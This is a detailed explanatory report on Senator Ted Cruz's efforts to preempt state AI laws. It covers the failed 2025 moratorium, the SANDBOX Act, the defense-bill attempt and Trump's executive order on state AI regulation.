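# Ted Cruz's promise to revive federal preemption of state AI laws after the 99–1 Senate defeat

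## The 99–1 vote and what Cruz promised afterwards

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In the spring of 2025 he led a Senate effort to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. The effort failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision from that year's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Later that month Cruz told reporters that the idea would return.

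Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Congress often preempts state laws by replacing them with a national rule. The 2025 proposal was called a "moratorium" because it would only have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years, without setting a national rule.

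Supporters argued that companies could not follow different rules in each state and still stay ahead of China. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling Cruz at a hearing in May that it was very difficult to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Opponents answered that Congress had passed almost nothing on AI, so a pause on state law would leave few rules in place. Lawmakers in all 50 states had introduced AI bills that year, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*.

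### How the moratorium changed

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, first proposed an AI moratorium in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. The House of Representatives put one into its version of the budget bill in May 2025. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the ban in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* as a way to help small companies succeed. He also thought state legislatures had grown attached to their own frameworks and would obstruct a federal one, as he said they had done with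 a privacy bill the year before.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so they used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes provisions that are not mainly about spending or revenue from these bills, and the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on what qualifies. A flat ban on enforcing state AI laws could not survive this rule because it would cost the Treasury nothing. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, The Texas Tribune reported. States would get the funds if they agreed not to regulate AI.

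Cruz's first Senate text, which *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) described on June 9, would have denied broadband funding to states that regulated AI. The funding came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which provides $42 billion in federal grants to extend internet access. MacDonough cleared the provision on June 21, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported, but reopened her review within days because of the amount of money at stake.

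Cruz put the figure at $500 million in new money that the bill would add to BEAD for AI infrastructure. On June 25 he released a revised text that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". A summary from his Senate Commerce Committee stressed that the conditions applied only to a state that "voluntarily chooses" to take a share. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the wording still held all $42 billion "hostage". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported both her charge and Cruz's denial.

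The dispute was over the federal government's power to take money back from states. It had already committed the original BEAD grants to the states, but they still needed its approval to spend them. Under Cruz's text, if a state accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could cancel its grant. Cruz's office said a state could avoid this by declining the new money. Cantwell's office replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could take away that choice by allotting the new money to every state and refusing to approve the broadband plans of those that turned it down. The two offices still disagreed on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

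Outside lawyers leaned towards Cantwell's reading. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought a court would most likely apply the plain text to all $42.45 billion. They also noted that the clause said no state "may enforce" its AI laws, without making loss of the grant the only penalty. An AI company could then have sued to block a state law, which would have made the clause much more than a condition on a grant.

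On June 27 Senate Democrats announced MacDonough's ruling that the pause could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). If participation was as voluntary as Cruz's office insisted, a state such as California could decline its share and keep enforcing its laws. That was hard to reconcile with Lutnick's promotion of the same provision as the end of "the chaos of 50 different state laws".

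### The deal with Blackburn and its collapse

Among Republicans, Cruz most needed the support of Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and she had spent years trying to get child-safety rules for the internet through Congress. Over the weekend of June 28, the two senators agreed on a compromise, amendment 2602, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. It cut the pause from ten years to five and listed kinds of state law that could survive: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

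A law on the list also had to be "generally applicable" and deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, but the amendment did not define such a burden. A state that wanted to enforce a child-safety law against a chatbot company might first have had to persuade a judge that the law did not burden chatbots too heavily. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied against the moratorium from the start, called this a loophole that would affect many child-safety laws and "even the ELVIS Act". The Senate Commerce Committee included the group's statement in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology expected a flood of lawsuits.

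The amendment also left unclear how much BEAD money a state could lose. It bound only states that took some of the new $500 million, but its clause on taking money back covered all "grant funds awarded" to such a state, not just the new money. On its face, this meant a state that accepted a small AI grant could have put its whole broadband award at risk.

Opposition among Republicans outside the Senate was already broad. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked the leaders of both chambers in a June 27 letter to remove the provision. In the letter, quoted by CFO Dive, they supported the bill and Trump's AI ambitions but opposed a clause that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Forty state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also objected, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The conservative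 Heritage Foundation and the populists around former Trump adviser Steve Bannon opposed it too. Even in Texas, where the governor had just signed a sweeping AI law, Republican state senator Angela Paxton called Cruz's provision "federal overreach".

The deal lasted less than a day. Late on Monday, June 30, Blackburn withdrew, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". The Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* reports that she wanted Congress to first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, both of which would preempt state law. So she accepted preemption in principle, but not without federal protection to replace the state laws. Cruz replied "The night is young" when asked about her withdrawal.

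Blackburn then approached Cantwell, according to Cantwell's office, and together they offered amendment 2814, whose operative text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate reached it after four in the morning on Tuesday, during an all-night series of votes on the budget bill. Cruz called up the compromise, spoke for it, withdrew it, and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call, and 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the section.

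Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the one vote against removing the moratorium. He told The Dispatch that a patchwork of state rules would be a huge mistake because China was not regulating AI province by province. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

### What the count does and does not measure

Cruz blamed outsiders for the defeat. "Our deal would have passed easily," he told the Senate, until "the other side backed out". He listed those he said had hated the moratorium: China, California governor Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and "transgender groups and radical leftwing groups". He added that Trump had called the agreement terrific. As Brown and O'Brien noted, he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general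 and state legislators who had opposed it. Trump had said nothing specific about the moratorium in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), so the evidence for his support is Cruz's report of a private call.

Cruz was probably right, though, that the moratorium had come close to surviving. The Associated Press wrote that it "seemed on its way to passing" before conservative campaigners wore down its support. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive.

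A compromise that kept Blackburn on board could have left opponents of the provision one vote short. If all 47 Democrats voted to strike it, they needed four Republicans, and before the deal The Texas Tribune had named four leading Republican opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and Susan Collins of Maine came out against the provision. By Monday night, Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) counted at least four Republicans on record against it.

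From that point the provision was very likely lost, and the remaining senators had little reason to vote for it. Cruz acknowledged this when he said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". If Blackburn had accepted his proposal for a voice vote, there would have been no recorded tally. The 99–1 figure is a poor estimate of how many senators oppose preemption, because the 99 include Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor.

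The moratorium failed even though reconciliation gave Cruz the lowest threshold the Senate offers, on a bill that his party was desperate to pass. Alix Fraser of Issue One, a group that opposed the moratorium, called the budget package "the best possibility for something this bad to get through" in Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails*. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes, so Cruz would need at least seven Democrats even if every Republican agreed, and in July 2025 the Republicans did not. After the break with Blackburn, Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that her withdrawal had damaged trust in both chambers. Unnamed people close to the situation said that the outcome could complicate the path of bills such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn sponsors.

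### What Cruz said about a return

Much of what is reported as Cruz's vow comes from other people. On the day of the vote, Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* reported that he "has threatened to bring the measure back", but the excerpt on a California state senate website includes no supporting quotation from him. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, wrote more cautiously that Cruz "may attempt" separate legislation. The clearest early pledge, "We're still gonna work it", came from Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

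Cruz's first quoted comments on reviving the moratorium date from mid-July 2025, when he told reporters that it would "absolutely" come back, though "time will tell" in what form, according to The Dispatch. This is the closest thing to a promise on record, but it consists of two quoted fragments in a reporter's sentence, with no bill or date.

On September 16, Whitford (2025), in *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*, quoted Cruz as saying that the plan to block state AI laws for a decade was "not at all dead". He almost certainly said this at Politico's AI and Tech Summit in Washington, held the same day. The law firm Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025) also records him suggesting there that a ten-year moratorium remained possible. MeriTalk reported that he argued at the summit for "one clear federal standard" and based his case on Congress's constitutional power over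 interstate commerce. He had just introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies seek temporary waivers of federal rules, as the first in a planned series.

Someone at an Axios summit that week asked him directly about a state moratorium. According to PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, an automated transcript, he answered that AI could not develop reasonably under "50 contradictory standards in 50 states". He was arguing for preemption but did not promise to revive it. *We Must Do Both*, his Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the two appearances, does not mention the moratorium.

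So there is a firm prediction that the moratorium would return, and a later insistence that it was still alive. There is no explicit first-person vow, of the kind "I will introduce a bill to do this", in any of these statements. Because Cruz left the form open, it seems fair to count any measure that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws, whether or not it looks like the text of 2025. An attempt can then get as far as any of six stages:

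1. Someone publishes a text. Until there is wording, nobody can tell which state laws would fall, and the fight over "undue or disproportionate burden" shows how much can hang on a phrase.
2. A member of Congress introduces it as a bill, which then goes to a committee.
3. The committee holds a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on.
4. The House and Senate pass it. In the Senate this normally takes 60 votes to end debate and then a majority. The alternative is unanimous consent, a shortcut without a recorded vote that any one senator can stop by objecting.
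5. It becomes law, in most cases by the president's signature on a text that both chambers have passed.
6. It changes what states can enforce. A law can reach the fifth stage and miss this one, for instance if it only attaches a condition to money that states are free to refuse.

Cruz has a good deal of control over the first three stages. He can write and introduce a bill at any time, and as chairman he schedules his committee's markups, although Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expected a full AI framework to need the Judiciary Committee as well. From the fourth stage on, he depends on other people's votes. A provision can also skip the early stages if it is attached to a larger bill that Congress feels it must pass. The moratorium passed the House and reached the Senate floor this way in 2025.

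## Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

On September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, Cruz published a framework for federal AI legislation and introduced the first bill under it, the SANDBOX Act. He presented both at a Senate hearing. In the framework, he asks Congress to override state AI laws but offers no legal text for doing so. The bill would allow waivers only of federal rules and would leave state laws as they are. Even so, supporters and critics have often treated the two as one plan.

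### The five parts of the framework

The titles below come from R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, and most of the detail comes from Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

1. **Unleash American innovation and long-term growth.** This part includes the waiver program, faster permits for AI infrastructure such as data centers, and access to federal datasets for training AI models.
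2. **Protect free speech in the age of AI.** Cruz wants to stop government censorship, including foreign censorship of Americans, and to overhaul the AI goals of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
3. **Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation.** This part covers state laws and foreign ones.
4. **Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans.** The targets are impersonation scams and AI-generated sexual images of children.
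5. **Defend human value and dignity.** Cruz wants more attention to bioethics in federal policy and opposes "AI-driven eugenics".

The third part of the framework calls on Congress to "clarify federal standards to prevent burdensome state AI regulations". The wording suggests a national rule that would replace state laws, whereas the moratorium would only have paused them. Roll Call reported that Cruz did not explain at the hearing what the federal standard would contain. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) says only that the line "likely refers" to the debate over preemption. The line does not specify whether Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for instance, would survive. The framework therefore barely reaches the first of the six stages, a published text, on state law.

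The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, nonetheless linked the framework to what it called Cruz's pledge to reintroduce the moratorium. Cruz gave it some reason to at the hearing, when he asked Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whether the administration supported preempting state laws such as California's and Colorado's. Kratsios answered that a patchwork of state rules favored large companies with "armies of lawyers", and that his office looked at preemption closely. When Cruz then attacked Colorado's law, Kratsios called it "a very good example" of why preemption was needed, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026).

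Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the June compromise, defended the states at the same hearing. She argued that they had stepped in because Congress had failed to protect creative work from AI companies. But she welcomed Cruz's sandbox proposal and mentioned her own bill for a similar program in quantum technology. Cruz may have started with the sandbox partly because it did not reopen the dispute over state law.

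### What the bill does about state law

In a regulatory sandbox, the government lets companies test a product for a limited time without enforcing some of its usual rules. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, Wyoming and Arizona followed in 2019, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Cruz would have OSTP run a federal version for AI.

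No clause in Cruz's bill, S. 2750, overrides or suspends a state law, or penalizes a state for having one. The *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let companies seek waivers only of federal agency rules and related guidance. Under its subsection on states, OSTP would cooperate with similar state programs by sharing information, coordinating reviews, accepting joint applications and trying to harmonize testing. In a joint application, any relief from state rules would still have to come from the state. Another clause bars reading the bill to "affect any other provision of law" outside the waiver. Kraus likewise concluded that the program could not rescind state laws. The program also could not waive federal statutes.

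The text of S. 2750 does not support claims from both sides that it would limit state AI laws. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* lists it among bills that "function as a moratorium" by blocking states from passing and enforcing their own AI laws. The Alliance for the Future, which supports the bill, praised it for helping to avoid "a patchwork of state laws". A company might argue in court that a state law defeated the purpose of its federal waiver, since judges sometimes set aside state laws that obstruct a federal program, but the bill's clause protecting other provisions of law would make that case hard to win.

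### How a company would get a waiver

OSTP would have a year from enactment to open the program, and would have to take public comment before publishing its criteria for judging risk. Any person or company under federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a US-based business or planned to set one up within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement. OSTP's director could also apply to waive any rule, and companies could then ask to use that waiver.

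An applicant would name each rule it wanted waived and explain why. It would also describe how its product would benefit consumers, create jobs, expand economic opportunities, advance AI or make its own business more efficient. The bill joins these benefits with "or", so one appears to be enough.

The applicant would then have to explain why the benefits outweighed the risks to health and safety, and the risks of economic damage and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". Kraus reported that the US Chamber of Commerce has asked OSTP to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned down loan applicants. If an AI system wrongly refused someone a loan, it would not physically harm their property, so an agency could probably weigh the loss only as an unfair practice.

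OSTP would have 14 days to send a completed application to each agency responsible for one of the rules. Each agency would then have 90 days to approve or refuse it, and could ask for 30 more. If it refused, it would have to describe the risks, estimate how likely they were, and explain why it could not approve part of the request. It could also recommend changes, which the applicant would have 60 days to make. The agency would then have up to 60 days to review the new version.

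If the agency missed its deadline, OSTP would presume that the agency had no objection and could go ahead with the waiver. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP, whose director would have 60 days to decide whether the company had answered the agency's concerns. The director could grant the waiver over the agency's objection. Kraus pointed out that this power would cover applications the director had submitted, so the same official would make the request and rule on the appeal.

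A waiver would take effect only after the company signed an agreement with OSTP and the agency on how to limit the risks. For two years, the government could not fine or prosecute the company for breaking the waived rule, as long as the company kept to the agreement. The company would have to tell the public that it was in the program and report any harmful incident within 72 hours. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages.

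Each year OSTP would tell Congress who had received waivers, which rules it had waived, and what benefits and harms had followed. In a separate annual message, it would list rules that Congress should amend or repeal. Congress could act on that list through a fast-track procedure that needs only simple majorities and allows no Senate filibuster. The moratorium had the same advantage under reconciliation, but Congress could use this procedure only against federal rules. The program would end 12 years after OSTP opened it.

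### A ten-year waiver

Many federal transport rules assume that a human is operating the vehicle, a problem the Foundation for American Innovation raised with OSTP, according to Kraus. Suppose the SANDBOX Act became law on January 1, 2027, OSTP opened the program exactly a year later, and a large AI developer with a fleet of driverless trucks asked for a waiver of one such rule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
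| February 1, 2028 | The company applies to OSTP. |
| February 15, 2028 | OSTP sends the application to the Department of Transportation on the last day allowed. |
| May 15, 2028 | The department approves on the last day of its 90. |
| July 1, 2028 | The signed agreement takes effect and the first two-year term begins. |
| July 1 of 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036 | Each of the four renewals begins. |
| June 30, 2038 | The last term ends, and the company must follow the rule again. |
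| January 1, 2040 | The program closes. |

Under the bill, OSTP would decide renewals without the department, and would have to grant each one unless the company had broken its agreement without correcting the problem or circumstances had materially changed. A company that started its first term after January 2030 would probably not get the full ten years, because the program would close first.

The trucking company would still have to follow state law throughout the federal waiver. If it was large enough to fall under California's Senate Bill 53, it would have to publish a safety framework for its most advanced AI models. New York's RAISE Act could also apply. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) describes the new state office that regulates how large developers deploy such models under that act. If a state required a permit for driverless trucks, or a human in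 the cab, the waiver would not remove the requirement. State traffic laws would still apply, and someone hurt in a crash could still sue for negligence. Only the state, or a different federal law, could release the company from these duties.

### The arguments over the sandbox

Supporters think agencies write rules and then forget them. R Street cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated. A temporary waiver would show whether the public is worse off without an old rule. Kratsios pointed to a drone program from Trump's first term, which he credited with supplying the data for a federal rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight.

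The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* includes supportive statements from Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. Microsoft thanked Cruz and looked forward to working on the bill, while Meta praised its "broad scope". The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, liked that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators".

Critics object to this shift. Public Citizen, a consumer group, accused Cruz of putting public safety on the "chopping block" for "corporate immunity", Hendrix and Lennett reported in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (2025). Its accountability advocate, J.B. Branch, said companies with untested products could get "hall passes" from the rules meant to protect people, according to Roll Call. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter against the bill, and its summary, *Letter Opposing S. 2750*, highlights that the waivers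 could last up to a decade.

The White House's power over the agencies also troubled Democrats on the committee. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, whose state had opened its own AI sandbox that summer, doubted that OSTP was the right place for a federal one, "if we need one at all". Cantwell asked Kratsios whether he imagined a White House AI czar "waving a wand every day saying no and yes". Kratsios, speaking about sandboxes in general, replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." Under Cruz's bill, the agencies would decide first, but OSTP could reverse their refusals.

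Some critics went further and warned that companies could buy their way out of safety laws, a charge reported under the headline *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. The program does not exist, so there is no evidence of favoritism in it, but the bill leaves room for it. The director of OSTP works for the president and could help a company fill in its application, overrule the agency that refused it, and later renew the waiver. Published criteria, written reasons and the yearly list of recipients would make favors easier to spot. Court review might be a weaker check because the bill's list of decisions that people can challenge in court omits OSTP's rulings on appeals, although a judge might hear such a case under general administrative law.

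At the hearing, Cruz said a sandbox is "not a free pass" because people who use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". He pointed to judges who were already applying consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI. He was right about private lawsuits, which the bill protects. But a company with a waiver would not be following quite the same laws as everyone else, because for ten years it could do things the government would punish a competitor for doing. Contract and negligence law, two of the safeguards Cruz relied on, are also mostly state law.

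### The bill's progress, and the missing preemption bill

Cruz introduced S. 2750 without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which he chairs. A week later, it still had no cosponsors, and Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* described it as pending in committee. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, showed no cosponsors and no action since the day of introduction.

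That left the bill at the second stage nine months after Cruz introduced it. He could have scheduled a markup himself, and he had White House support. Reason reported that the White House asked Congress for AI sandboxes again in March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

Even if the SANDBOX Act passed, states could go on enforcing all their AI laws. To override those laws, Cruz would need a bill based on the third part of his framework. The day after the launch, Erwin noted in a supportive article, *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, that only the sandbox bill existed in writing, and expected legislation on the other parts "shortly". In January 2026 Kraus still described the SANDBOX Act as the first step and discussed no preemption bill by Cruz. No such bill in his name appears to have followed. A draft that would override state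 AI laws emerged in September 2026, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but it came from negotiations among senators.

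## The defence bill attempt and the White House's own measures

On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) reported that the plan urged agencies to keep AI-related federal money away from states with "burdensome AI regulations". According to Construction Dive, the plan also recommended that the government respect states' rights to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Neither passage explains how to tell a burdensome law from a prudent one. Cruz is not reported to have had a part in the funding clause, but it used federal money as leverage over states, much as his broadband condition had.

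### The defense bill

In November the White House went back to Congress to seek preemption. Members often attach unrelated measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill, because it is so likely to become law. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, said party leaders were considering adding a national moratorium on state AI laws to it. On November 18 Trump asked Congress to put preemption in the defense bill or pass it some other way. He wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", Fox News reported.

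The defence bill attempt never reached the first of the six stages, a published text. Drafts in circulation ranged from a copy of California's new law on large AI developers to a limited form of preemption, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). Adams (2025) wrote in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* that the precise language was still unknown as late as December 2.

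Accounts of Cruz's role differ. Adams cites an Axios report that Cruz and Scalise had sought support on Capitol Hill for preemption language. GigaLaw's *White House Plan to Block States' AI Laws Called Likely to Fail* also attributes the proposal to the two men, and cites unnamed sources as saying "it's dead". But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) names Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as leading the effort.

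Cruz described the White House as leading the effort. "The president is pressing forward," he told reporters in November, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. "We'll see what happens." In early December he told Fox News that discussions were continuing, "but it is the White House that is driving". He probably helped promote the language, but no draft with his name on it became public.

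The proposal met resistance from the people who write the defense bill. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill had historically taken on outside provisions only when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agreed. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* quotes him as saying they had not agreed in this case. The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. For AI, one of those committees was presumably Senate Commerce, so Cruz would have needed the consent of Cantwell, who had fought his moratorium all summer.

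Democrats could also threaten the whole bill, since it needed 60 votes in the Senate. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2025) released on November 20, Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts urged their colleagues to oppose the bill if it contained a moratorium. Brian Schatz of Hawaii was open to a federal standard that preempted the states, but he objected that a pause without one would stop states from acting while Congress worked out what to do.

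Several Republicans had similar doubts. Rounds wanted Congress to borrow ideas from the states for a national policy, and preferred to leave state laws in place until Congress had one. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) reported that Hawley called it "crazy" to override states that had passed laws to protect children. According to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in".

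On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though he was still looking at other places, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators released the bill's final text on December 7 without the provision.

### The executive order

The White House's fallback was a draft executive order against state AI laws. The draft had leaked in November, and officials had shelved it while preemption could still pass in the defense bill. By December 5 it was under consideration again, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump promised a "ONE RULE" order on December 8 and signed it on December 11, with Cruz standing beside him.

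The text, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full, is a set of instructions to federal officials:

- **Justice Department:** The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.
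- **Commerce Department:** The secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- **Broadband money:** Commerce also had 90 days to make states on that list ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid for building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
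- **Other grants:** Agencies had to consider whether they could limit discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce it while they received the money.
- **Federal Communications Commission (FCC):** Within 90 days of the Commerce list, its chairman had to open a proceeding on a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
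- **Federal Trade Commission (FTC):** Its chairman had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs.
- **Legislation:** Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that preempts state laws. The order set no deadline.

The recommendation could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The White House could exempt other topics. These exemptions applied only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force could still challenge a child-safety law in court.

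The broadband clause put far more money at stake than Cruz's final Senate text had. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a policy group, told Government Technology that about $21 billion remained in the broadband program, potentially for uses other than deployment, such as teaching digital skills. The Senate parliamentarian had let Cruz attach his conditions to only $500 million.

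### Why the order could not preempt state law

An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials, not a federal law, so it can displace state law only if Congress has already granted that power. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Government Technology that Congress has undisputed authority to preempt state AI laws but "the President does not." The order called for the administration to work with Congress on a national standard. Until Congress acted, the White House had to rely on lawsuits, agency action and federal funding.

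The government could argue in court that a state law interferes with interstate commerce. Judges have long read the Constitution's grant of commerce power to Congress as an implied limit on the states. Hall thought the government would probably lose such a case if the state law governed only how companies operate inside that state. He also doubted that the government had standing, meaning a direct enough stake in the dispute to sue. AI companies would have a better claim, and he found it "telling" that they had not brought these cases.

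Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law under powers that Congress has given them. The FTC's theory relies on its power to punish deceptive practices. If users expect accurate answers and a company secretly alters them to serve some other goal, the company may be deceiving its customers. Under this theory, a state law that required such deception would conflict with federal law and be preempted. The FTC (2026) applied this reasoning to Colorado's AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination in important decisions. It suggested that the law pushed companies to alter their models' outputs for ideological reasons.

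The weak point in the FTC's theory is that it depends on companies concealing how they adjust their models. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the policy as aimed at "undisclosed objectives". A company could presumably tell users that it adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law, which would make it hard to argue that it was deceiving them. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law could be deceptive, and that the agency lacked authority to preempt state laws anyway. A policy statement also does not bind courts, so a judge would have to accept the FTC's theory before a state had to stop enforcing its law.

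Whether the administration can attach conditions to federal money depends on what Congress allowed when it created the program. Garner saw nothing in the broadband law that would let the administration withhold broadband funds over AI rules. Even if such a condition were lawful, a state could refuse the money and keep its AI law.

### What came of the instructions

The administration met its first deadline and then missed the next three.

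| Instruction | Due | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9; supported xAI's side in two states |
| Commerce list of state laws | March 11, 2026 | Late; still unpublished on April 24 |
| Broadband conditions | March 11, 2026 | Late; still missing on April 24 |
| Conditions on other grants | No date | No sign of withheld money by mid-June |
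| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in April |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed that summer; comments closed on July 31 |
| Recommendation to Congress | No date | Published in March 2026 |

The missing Commerce list delayed much of the rest. The FCC's deadline depended on it. So did the broadband conditions, because a state could lose money only if its law was on the list. Its absence was also one reason the task force had filed no lawsuits in its first weeks, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Commerce did not answer questions for Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and there is no sign that it has published the list since.

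*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in mid-June that the White House had given no indication that it had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. That was true only of lawsuits the government had started itself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that in Colorado the Justice Department had relied on Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, to sue. The foundation expected the department to struggle more without a private plaintiff, and noted that each lawsuit could deal with only one law. Colorado had revised its law by July, but it is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced the change.

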